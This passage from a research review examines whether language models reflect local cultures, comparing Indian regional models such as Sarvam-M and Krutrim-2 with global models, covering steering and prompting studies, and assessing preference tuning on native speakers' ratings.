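The study compared six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones (GPT-4o and versions of Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Aya). One test of values used the ten questions behind the cultural map, which each model answered 100 times, and the other used 94 Pew questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The two tests of practices were a quiz with 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States, and a set of etiquette scenarios, 29 of them set in India.

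When the researchers asked the map questions in English without mentioning India, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States is. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian models only 6%. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but also closer to the United States.

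On the Pew questions, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three Indian models were roughly neutral. Sarvam-M's average nCAD was −0.22, so it leaned 22% of the way from neutral to fully American. Only Aryabhatta (7%) and Gajendra (4%) leaned significantly towards India when asked in Hindi.

All twelve models did better on the American quiz questions than on the Indian ones. GPT-4o, for example, got 98% and 85%. The two sets may not be equally hard, so it is more informative to compare an Indian model with the global model its developers started from, since both answered the same questions. The study allows four such comparisons:

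| Global model → Indian model | Quiz about India | Indian etiquette | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

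Some of the changes in the quiz and etiquette scores are very small. Sarvam-M's two-point fall on the quiz amounts to about one question out of 46. Its 26-point fall on etiquette is much harder to dismiss, because it amounts to seven or eight scenarios out of 29.

All four Indian models scored closer to Indian opinion than the models they were built from, Aryabhatta by a wide margin. But most of them also moved closer to American opinion, so the difference between the two similarities changed much less. Agarwal and colleagues base their conclusions on that difference and report the separate scores in an appendix. Sarvam-M's similarity to American opinion exceeds its similarity to Indian opinion by 0.11, compared with 0.10 for Mistral. The Indian training therefore seems to have left the models' lean toward American opinion about the same.

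The rise in similarity does not prove that the models learned anything about India, because a model's score can also rise when it becomes less certain. Indian answers to the question about military rule, for example, are widely spread. A model that gave each of the five answers a probability of 20% would have a similarity of about 0.86 to India and 0.54 to the United States without having learned anything about India. Gajendra and Airavata, which are about equally similar to both countries and scored close to chance (33%) on etiquette, may be neutral because of this kind of uncertainty.

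### What the models suggested to Indian writers

The researchers also recruited 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking a boss for a holiday. One group wrote without help. The others saw suggestions as they typed, from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or a Sarvam-M that had been told it was helping an Indian user.

For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai. Yousafzai is Pakistani, so "not Indian" does not always mean Western. Sarvam-M did better on festivals, where it typically suggested Diwali while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When its input showed that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite".

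Agarwal and colleagues also measured how closely each assisted text resembled those that Indians had written alone. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with Sarvam-M when it was given information about the user. Using an Indian model made a detectable but small difference. The rise in Indian first suggestions from 8% to 100% suggests that Sarvam-M could already name many Indian foods and celebrities but did not treat its user as Indian by default. A developer could correct this default, which is strange for a model built for India, with one sentence of instructions, but the clichés would take more work to fix.

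### Translated instructions and other explanations

Agarwal and colleagues blame instruction data that is translated or scarce. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra were all trained on machine translations of English datasets, which keep the subjects and opinions of the originals. This explanation is plausible because Bhatia and colleagues found that instruction tuning quickly gives a model the stances in its training responses.

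The results fit this explanation only loosely. Airavata and Gajendra, which learned from translated instructions, were neutral on the Pew questions. Aya, which learned from a large and genuinely multilingual collection, leaned towards the United States. Nanda did too, although its developers had continued its pretraining on 65 billion tokens of Hindi. That is still very little compared with the trillions of mostly English tokens used to train the Llama model they started from.

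Another possible cause is forgetting, in which the Indian training erased some of what the models had learned earlier. Gajendra's score fell by 12 points on the Indian quiz questions and by 9 on the American ones, which looks like a general loss. Forgetting explains Sarvam-M's results less well, because its score rose by 4 points on American etiquette but fell by 26 on Indian etiquette. If forgetting is the main problem, developers could reduce it by mixing some of the old training material with the new, whether or not they collect more native data.

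Poor instruction-following probably accounts for part of Sarvam-M's loss. In the easiest version of the etiquette test, the question states the rule, for example that people in the culture avoid eating with their left hand, so a model needs no knowledge of India to answer it. Sarvam-M still got only 64% of the Indian scenarios right, compared with 78% for Mistral, and it also trailed on the American ones (77% to 88%). The researchers counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with culture. Poor instruction-following cannot explain the lean in the answers to the Pew questions, though, because the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

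Model size matters less than one might expect. Small models know less, and the Indian models, with between 7 and 24 billion weights, are far smaller than the leading ones, but the table compares models of about the same size. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study, scored 53% on Indian etiquette, below Mistral's 61%.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the Western tilt on the cultural map may be due less to training data than to the practice of testing models with ten survey questions in English. They cite the Arabic model AceGPT, whose refusals kept it off the map, and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which trained heavily on Chinese text but landed on the self-expression side. The Qwen2.5 models' positions ranged from 1.81 to 3.38 and did not follow model size. However, Sarvam-M also leaned towards the United States on 94 other questions, and the ten survey questions have no bearing on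 whether it suggests sushi.

### Whether Krutrim-2 was trained from scratch

If an Indian company did pretrain Krutrim-2 from scratch, as Agarwal and colleagues suppose, its American lean cannot come from a foreign model underneath.

Krutrim's technical report does not support the claim that the company trained its model from scratch. It describes the model as "built on the Mistral-NeMo architecture" and pretrained on English, code, books, machine-written text and hundreds of billions of tokens in Indian languages, but it never uses the words "from scratch" and does not disclose the starting weights. An architecture is only a design, so Krutrim could have used Mistral NeMo's and still trained its own weights. But NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* reports that Krutrim was developing an Indian model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", a finished model that NVIDIA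 had built with the French company Mistral.

An Indian government registry of AI models supports the same conclusion. Its entry for Ola Krutrim's *Krutrim-2 Instruct* (2025) repeats the phrase about the architecture, while the entries for two smaller Indian models, Dhir-2B and Dhir-5B, state that their developer pretrained them from scratch. Companies have good reason to advertise pretraining from scratch when they have done it. Krutrim-2 therefore most likely started from Mistral NeMo's weights. Krutrim has published the finished model, so a researcher could check this by comparing the two sets of weights.

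If Krutrim-2 is an adapted model, its lean is much less surprising and no longer counts against the data hypothesis in *Fluent but Foreign*. The study would then have no clear case of an Indian model trained from scratch, so it could not show whether training from scratch would help.

Training a model from scratch might not do much to align it with local culture, because it can still pick up traits of foreign models through its training data. Krutrim reports that its first model, Krutrim-1, sometimes claimed that another AI laboratory had built it, and attributes this partly to machine-written text on the web.

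### Language ability and alignment in Europe

Rystrøm and colleagues asked more generally whether models get closer to the values of a language's speakers as they get better at the language. They studied Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

For each topic, they calculated what share of real survey respondents were in favour and what share of the model's imagined respondents were. The rank correlation between the two lists of shares is the model's alignment. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

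alignment = a(model) + b × consistency + c(family, language) × ability

Ability is the model's average score on tests in the language. Consistency is how well its answers agree across repeated questions on the same topic. The term a(model) gives each model its own baseline. The coefficient c has a separate value for each combination of model family and language, so a positive c for Gemma in Danish means that Gemma models that score higher on the Danish tests also match the survey better.

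For Gemma, c was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it was positive in English (0.11), statistically indistinguishable from zero in Portuguese and Danish, and negative in Dutch (−0.19). Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help up to a threshold, beyond which other factors matter more. That would explain the difference between the families, but each has only three models, so one unusual model could also produce it.

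Consistency, with a coefficient of 0.62, predicted alignment far better than ability did. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything else. Even so, the best alignment in the study was only about 0.4.

When writing in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to Dutch speakers. Three were closer to Americans than to Danish speakers when writing in Danish, and none were closer to Americans than to Portuguese speakers when writing in Portuguese. The amount of available text does not explain this order well, since Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish.

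The effect of language is no more predictable in newer models. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three leading models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas to people from ten countries. Writing in the user's native language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's.

### An earlier result from Egypt

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, reached a more hopeful conclusion about local text. The researchers paired 303 Egyptian respondents in the World Values Survey with 303 American respondents of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They described each person to four models, asked the models to answer 30 of the survey's questions as that person, and compared the answers with the person's real ones.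 They gave partial credit for near misses and left out questions on which the paired Egyptian and American agreed.

The most useful comparison is between Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, and AceGPT, which Chinese and Saudi researchers made by training Llama 2 further on Arabic and English. With Arabic prompts, AceGPT scored 49.5% on the Egyptian answers, compared with 44.7% for Llama 2. With English prompts, AceGPT scored 54.6% on the American answers, compared with 63.9% for Llama 2. The further training moved the model's answers somewhat closer to those of Egyptians, but moved them away from those of Americans by about twice as much.

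AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the mixture of languages in pretraining affects alignment, but the results for their other two models make this doubtful. Of the four models prompted in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched the Egyptian answers best (50.2%), although it trained mostly on English. mT0, which had the most balanced mixture of languages, scored 46.7%. The models also differed in many ways besides language, so isolating the effect of the pretraining mixture would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures. The study is reasonable evidence that extra training in Arabic helped one model a little in 2024.

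### Chinese models and American values

China offers a better test of whether a shortage of text is the problem, because Chinese developers have plenty of native text and build some of the world's strongest models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4. The models answered a questionnaire on moral attitudes and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers compared the models' priorities with those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents.

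All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, their average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a model's Chinese origin reduced this gap by only 0.03. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese helped slightly. The models resembled Americans mainly in finding homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

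The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence, because even the average Chinese answer to it was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The survey questions do not have this problem. The tilt persisted in Chinese and on questions outside the cultural map, so Nguyen and Ahmad's objection to ten English questions cannot explain it.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, since the developers keep their training data secret. One possible cause is that about half of the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Training the models to be harmless may also have taught them a liberal view of what counts as harm. Under any of these explanations, a model could be trained on a great deal of native text and still be influenced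 more by other material. If this happens with Chinese models, adding more Hindi web pages to an Indian model's training data may well achieve little unless its developers also change the later stages of training.

### Regional models in 2026

Indian developers now train on far more text in local languages, but much of it is still translated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used a Google model to translate English documents into about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in Indian languages. The public collection FineWeb-2 contains only about 40 billion words in those languages. NVIDIA used part of the translated text, along with native text, to continue pretraining its own model, and is releasing the whole collection. Developers previously used translation as a shortcut for instruction data, but they now use it in pretraining too, where a model is supposed to pick up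 how people live.

Other developers adapt foreign models with much more training than the older Indian models received. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the continued pretraining of an NVIDIA model on about 1.27 trillion tokens for eight Indian languages, almost twenty times as much text as Nanda's developers used. The model gained 12.9 points on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages. It lost 3.4 points on an English equivalent, so some forgetting occurs even at this scale, and neither test measures values.

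A few groups train models from scratch. The Dhir models are one example, and NVIDIA reports that the government-backed BharatGen project has built another model this way, with 17 billion parameters. Sarvam, the company behind Sarvam-M, has since set out to train foundation models for India under a government programme, though NVIDIA lists its own Nemotron datasets among the tools Sarvam used.

Agarwal and colleagues observe that developers judge regional models mostly on language skills. Even tests labelled as cultural may not cover values. Krutrim-2 scored 0.88 on its developer's test of "Indian cultural context", just behind GPT-4o at 0.89. That score measures how closely a response resembles a reference text, so it could not have revealed the lean that Agarwal and colleagues found.

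Outside India, Yao and colleagues compared people from four Asian cultures with language models, including the regional models LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asia from Singapore. Telling these models to play members of a culture brought them closer to its people, but they were still poor substitutes for real participants. For the Arab world, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the values of AceGPT, as did Nguyen and Ahmad. AceGPT is an adaptation of Llama 2, which is several generations old. None of these studies tested a model built for Latin America or Africa.

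## Whether models already know local cultures and need only be asked

Sarvam-M suggested pizza and sushi to Indian writers, but once its input showed that the user was Indian, its first suggestions were all Indian. Cases like this are the basis of the main argument against needing local data, which is that models have already learned a great deal about most cultures from the web and fail because of how they are asked. If so, a developer who wants better answers for India should look for better ways to ask, which cost far less than new data.

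Research on recall in language models makes it plausible that they already know local cultures and need only be asked. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model's internal activations contained the correct answer while its output was wrong. Some models ranked the correct answer first and still failed to write it in a large number of attempts. The review also cites Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models are now limited more by recall than by what they have stored.

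Weak language skills can also hide what a model knows. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares general questions with questions about a local culture, each in English and in the local language, and calculates

knowledge gap = (local − English, on the culture) − (local − English, on general questions)

Suppose a model scores 10 points lower in Hindi than in English on general questions, but only 4 points lower on questions about India. The knowledge gap is then −4 − (−10), or 6 points in favour of Hindi. The measured gap favoured the local language in nearly every setting. Models seem to recall local facts more easily in that language, but their poorer command of it hides the advantage. The paper recommends better training in the language, so it supports the claim that models already have the knowledge, but not that developers need only ask for it.

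### Naming the country

In an example from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answers orange, as an American would, when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are. When the question mentions Japan, it correctly answers green.

To measure the effect, they gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one that fits the United States and one that fits Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. For example, a model might have to choose which of two first names is more likely "here". In the implicit version, only the language of the question indicated the country. The explicit version was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Most models did more than 10 percentage points better with the explicit version, and the small multilingual model Aya did 68 points better for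 Bangladesh.

This comparison changes the language as well as the context, so poor Bengali could account for part of Aya's gap. But the gap also shrank sharply when the researchers kept the local language and added a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, which poor language skills cannot explain. Some of the failures were also reasonable. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities, and a question about "here" cannot be answered until the user gives a location.

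Naming the country made the models' stories more alike and, according to another model acting as judge, more stereotypical. The researchers had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were to one another. The average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for one Gemma model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

Steering avoided much of this cost but achieved less. Veselovsky and colleagues took Gemma's activations for prompts that named a country, subtracted those for the same prompts without it, and added the difference while the model answered. The shares of answers that fitted the country were as follows (guessing would give 50%):

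| Country | No hint but the language | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Steering recovered a quarter of the possible gain for France and about 60% for Russia. The steered stories were almost as varied as those written without a hint, and the judge rated them less stereotypical than those written with the country named.

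A further result supports the elicitation view more strongly. The researchers averaged the steering vectors of the other countries and applied the result to Russian questions. The share of suitable answers rose from 55% to 69%, although no Russian prompts had gone into the vector. A similar improvement appeared when the options came from several cultures, which suggests that the vector did more than steer the model away from the American option. The model evidently contained some knowledge of Russia that a general push towards local answers could bring out. Still, choosing between George and Sergey requires much less knowledge than writing a believable story about a Russian family.

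### Steering with interpretable features

Khanuja and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested open-ended writing, but first checked whether a model distinguishes between countries internally. They removed the country names from short statements about 22 countries and trained a simple classifier to predict the country from the model's activations. Its macro-F1 was 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a country's statements that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions for that country that are right, and macro-F1 is the average across countries.) A perfect score was impossible because statements such as "tea is popular" fit many countries.

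Next, they looked for the features that reveal the country. They recorded the highest value that each of the sparse autoencoder's features reached in each statement, and calculated the mutual information between a feature's activation A and the country C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [ P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c)) ]

This value is zero if the feature carries no information about the country and grows as the feature becomes more informative. They built a steering vector for each country from the most informative features and added it at every layer while the model generated text.

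Without any hint, 33% of the responses from Gemma-2-9B, a model released in 2024, were closest to the United States and 27% to the United Kingdom. The researchers then compared steered responses to prompts that did not mention a country with unsteered responses to prompts that said "I am from Thailand" or the equivalent. Two other models judged which response was more faithful to the culture. Steering won 48% of the comparisons, lost 24% and tied the rest. It also won 53% and lost 17% when the responses were judged on whether they contained rarer cultural details. Steering combined with the sentence about the user's country beat that sentence alone in 55% of the comparisons on faithfulness.

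If the details in the steered stories are accurate, they are strong evidence of latent knowledge. The vector is a direction in the model's activations and contains no recipes or wedding customs, so the model must have already learned any accurate Thai details that appear. Thailand gained the most, with 19 wins and 3 losses.

The accuracy of the details is less certain. No Thai reader checked them, and a judging model could also rate an invented custom as rare. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength that scored higher than explicit prompting on cultural content. If they used the same prompts for this choice and for the final comparison, the result is biased in favour of steering. The 48% is also the best result from six configurations, and the prompt used for comparison was a single short sentence.

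The choice of countries matters most for the dispute about data. Khanuja and colleagues started with a collection covering more than 240 countries and regions but kept only those with at least 500 statements, which left none in South America or sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4.1 wrote the statements for the remaining countries, and another model checked them. The study therefore shows that a model can hold unused knowledge about countries that the web describes well. Even among these, steering alone did worse than naming the country in the cases of Egypt (5 wins, 11 losses) and Israel (5 wins, 10 losses).

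### Knowing without acting

Models can also infer where a user lives and still not use that information in their answers. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations with small clues to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format. The user then asked about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer showed. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American.

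With one clue, the best models identified the right country about 80% of the time, and with two, almost always. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. When the instructions told them to infer the user's background before answering, the larger models chose units about as well as they identified countries. The models already had the knowledge to identify the country and to choose its units, and the instruction was enough to make them combine the two.

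Miao and colleagues chose units because a country fixes them for everyone, which makes them an easy case. Taboos depend more on the situation. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some of their questions asked about a taboo directly, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. Others hid the taboo in an innocent request.

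For 68% of the taboos in English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo when asked directly but broke it when answering the disguised requests. It recognised and respected only another 27%. For Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, the figures were 63% and 29%. These counts probably overstate what the models know, since GPT-4o-mini answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly. But it gave offensive answers to 71% of the disguised requests, so ignorance can explain only a minority of the offensive answers.

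He and colleagues reduced the gap by training the models further on answers that respected taboos and on material from the World Values Survey. The share of taboos that Qwen3-8B recognised but broke fell from 63% to 22%. Much of this training must have taught the model when to use what it already knew. A prompt telling it to check for taboos first might have produced some of the same improvement without further training, as the instructions about units did.

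The gap is even clearer in stories. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people from 71 parts of India to read 540 stories that six models had set in those places. The readers found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. In one, an Odia wedding feast included pakhala, a fermented rice dish that people do not typically eat at such feasts. The researchers turned the errors into 1,683 quiz questions, and the models correctly answered 77% of those in English and 60% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 76% of these correctly in English.

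Failures of this kind do not always disappear when a model has the relevant fact. The Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture across the border. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a model that confirmed this when asked directly, but denied any connection when writing about the culture. Across the study, texts scored 8.50 out of 12 when the model had confirmed the relevant fact and 8.35 when it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the view that new facts would solve the problem, and shows that a correct answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how well a model will write about a culture.

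### Knowledge that is missing

*TALES* attributes models' errors mainly to a failure to use what they know, but *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) attributes a similar pattern to a lack of knowledge. Models answered 59 questions about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria, once with answer choices and once without. Models that did well with the choices did much worse without them, and the paper concludes that they "have not learned Igbo culture in any language".

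Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing one, so good multiple-choice scores are weak evidence that a model knows a culture. Most questions in *TALES* required a one-word answer without options, which makes its interpretation more convincing. Checking whether a different prompt produces the right answer is a better way to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or only needs to be asked differently. For the Igbo questions, switching between English and Igbo made little difference, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge in Igbo.

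*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) applies such a test to regional knowledge in many countries. It identifies questions that 23 models, taken together, answered no better than chance in either English or the local language. The models had probably never learned these facts. The questions were concentrated in particular countries, though a faulty set of questions from one country could also produce this pattern. For these countries, better prompts are unlikely to help much unless they supply the missing facts.

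Supplying facts in the prompt can also make answers worse. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, adding up to three pieces of relevant cultural knowledge to the prompt. The models did worse with a little added knowledge than with none. They improved once they had enough, and how much they needed varied by model. A user who mentions one custom may therefore get a worse answer than a user who mentions none, perhaps because the model relies too heavily on that custom.

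Zhang and colleagues also argue that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score by about 5 points on Chinese-language questions about Chinese culture, but by only 2 points on Spanish-language questions about Spanish-speaking cultures. The difference is small but consistent with reasoning mainly helping a model use what it already knows.

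### Side effects on values

Steering values is harder than steering the content of a story. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* tested three small models on everyday dilemmas built from the ten questions behind the cultural map. One dilemma asked whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers tried to move each model along one axis of the map and measured how far it moved along the other:

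E = |unintended change| / |intended change|

The average ratio was between 0.72 and 0.81, so making one of these models 1 unit more secular would also move it about three-quarters of a unit towards self-expression. That is a problem for a country such as Russia, where secular values go together with an emphasis on survival.

Human values on the two axes are also linked, with a correlation of 0.47 across countries, so the models may have learned a real pattern. But if the axes have similar spreads, that correlation corresponds to a ratio of only about 0.47, so the models seem to exaggerate the link. Combining steering with a prompt about the country reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but reduced it much less for the other two models. Steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by up to 8 points for Gemma.

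Prompts can also affect countries unevenly. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for prompts that bring a model closer to survey results. Some of these prompts improved the average but made the model worse for particular countries, which a developer who checks only the average would miss.

### Larger and newer models

If models only need to be asked well, larger ones should need less help, and in some respects they do. Veselovsky and colleagues measured a gap between explicit and implicit context of 37 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 20 points for one with 70 billion. Miao and colleagues found that step-by-step instructions worked best on larger models, while small ones still often chose the wrong units.

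Scale has done less to reduce the differences in how well models handle different cultures. *CultureForest* (2026) found that larger models reason better about cultural norms, but the gap between the countries they handle best and worst did not shrink, and it grew on questions of medium difficulty. *ADAGE* (2026) tested models on culturally grounded analogies in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights scored 86% in Japanese, 70% in Arabic and 41% in Amharic. Most models stayed close to chance in Amharic, whatever their size.

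More capable models do not always apply their cultural knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave offensive answers to 87% of the disguised English questions about taboos, compared with 71% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The leading models of 2026 respond strongly to cultural cues. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, naming the user's country made the advice of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini more collectivist by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. But a large shift can be inaccurate. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated their test of everyday norms with a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4's estimates still correlated at only 0.22 with the real differences between societies. Scaling has therefore made models better at using what they know, but they know some cultures better than others.

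### From customs to priorities

A model can describe a custom without reflecting how much it matters to the people who follow it. Any leading model can explain that many Koreans expect children to support their parents. A woman in Busan choosing between caring for her mother and taking a job in Seoul needs more than that, because her neighbours would weigh the two differently depending on her mother's health, her brothers' incomes and much else. A quiz cannot show whether a model weighs them as her neighbours would. In the comparison by MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues, GPT-4o matched residents' priorities better than its rivals only in France, Italy and Mexico, which gives some reason to doubt that models do.

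*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence on values. It compared models' responses to statements such as "Religion is _ to me" with the majority's answers in the World Values Survey. A small Llama model did not reliably give the American majority's answer to 117 of 237 questions. Adding five of the majority's answers to similar questions at the start of the prompt moved the model's answers closer to the majority's on 73% of the 117 questions and further away on 18%. The method also worked for other countries, with an improvement on 76% of the questions for Romania.

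The model had evidently learned which opinions tend to go together. For example, given that a person disagreed that immigration increases crime, it predicted that they would also disagree that immigration increases terrorism. Five answers were enough to draw on this knowledge, without further training. But the method aims only at the majority's answer, so a model that followed it perfectly would hide how divided a country is. The five answers also came from a survey of the population concerned, so the experiment shows how useful a little local data can be.

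Other work on elicitation depends on local data in the same way. The study of steering along the cultural map chose the steering strength that minimised the distance to each country's real survey results. Its prompts also worked better with a profile based on the country's survey answers than with the country's name alone, especially for Vietnam and India.

The elicitation view therefore refutes the claim that a model must always train on new local data, at least for the customs of countries that the web describes well. The claim is still plausible for communities whose knowledge is missing from the models, and it remains an open question for values. Local data are still needed to specify which answers a model should give and to check whether it gives them. The models that Bhagat and colleagues tested answered most questions in a quiz about Indian customs correctly, but it took readers from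 the places concerned to discover that nearly nine in ten of the models' stories contained at least one error.

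## Training on local people's judgments and on machine-generated substitutes

When better prompts are not enough, a developer can train the model further on examples bought from local people or written by a model. The argument for local data holds only if the human examples improve alignment and the generated ones work less well. There is decent evidence that a few thousand human judgments help a little. It is much less clear how generated data compares, because few studies have trained the same model on both.

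### Native speakers' ratings

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of human data. Its preference dataset contains 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 responses that native speakers rated. Most of the questions come from existing collections, from which the researchers removed general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. Few of the remaining questions concerned social norms or everyday life, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more. They searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" to find customs that people notice only after leaving home. One question in the dataset asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start.

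People can easily supply such knowledge, but it is hard to find on the web. Chinese annotators knew the answers to 96% of the questions about social norms and all of those about everyday life without looking them up. The best of Google's top ten results for the same questions scored less than 3 out of 10 on average.

The training works as follows:

1. Nine language models answer each question.
2. A native speaker rates every response from 1 to 10 for how well it fits the culture.
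3. The researchers pair the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one.
4. Direct preference optimization adjusts the model's weights to increase the margin m between the two responses:

m = log [p(better) / p₀(better)] − log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)]

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. If training makes the better response twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the margin m is log 2 + log 2, or log 4. The adjustment for each pair gets smaller as its margin grows.

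Guo and colleagues tested four models on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human-written answer, and its scores correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93).

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
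| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning improves strong models and does little for weak ones. Mistral, which gained least, fits this pattern, but Llama does not. Llama's Chinese score was almost as low as Mistral's before training, yet it rose by 1.10 points, the largest gain in the study. Llama may have learned more about China in pretraining than its initial answers showed. If so, the ratings mainly taught it to use that knowledge.

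Training on native text had a much larger effect than tuning on native ratings. The researchers also tested Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral further trained on Japanese text. That training had raised the Japanese scores by 1.1 to 3.1 points, and tuning on the ratings then added only 0.1 to 0.4. The scores mostly reflect knowledge and manners, so this result does not contradict the earlier finding that local-language text does little to change a model's opinions.

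### How much the native ratings contributed

Any preference tuning might improve a model's answers, so Guo and colleagues also trained the models on general preference datasets. Training on the native ratings gave better results than training on any of the general datasets in ten of the twelve combinations of model and language. The paper describes the general datasets as 3 to 17 times larger. This is true of the main ones in Arabic and Japanese, but the largest Chinese one had only about 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,513 in CARE.

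In Arabic, much of the improvement came without cultural data. Training on translated general preferences raised Gemma's score from 5.33 to 5.77, most of the way to the 5.85 it reached with CARE. In Chinese, the same kind of data slightly lowered Gemma's score, so the cultural questions or the native ratings must have produced the improvement there. The comparison doesn't show which, because most of the general data was both about other subjects and translated from English.

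Training on a quarter of the Chinese data, fewer than 400 pairs, visibly improved scores, especially in small models, and scores kept rising as the researchers added the rest. The paper reports an improvement of 74% in one case, but a percentage like this can sound larger than it is. For example, a rise from 2 to 3.5 on a ten-point scale is a 75% improvement.

The form of the data also mattered. Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40 when it was trained on the human-written answers alone, without comparisons of better and worse responses. A developer who collects only example answers from local people may therefore not get the improvement they hoped for.

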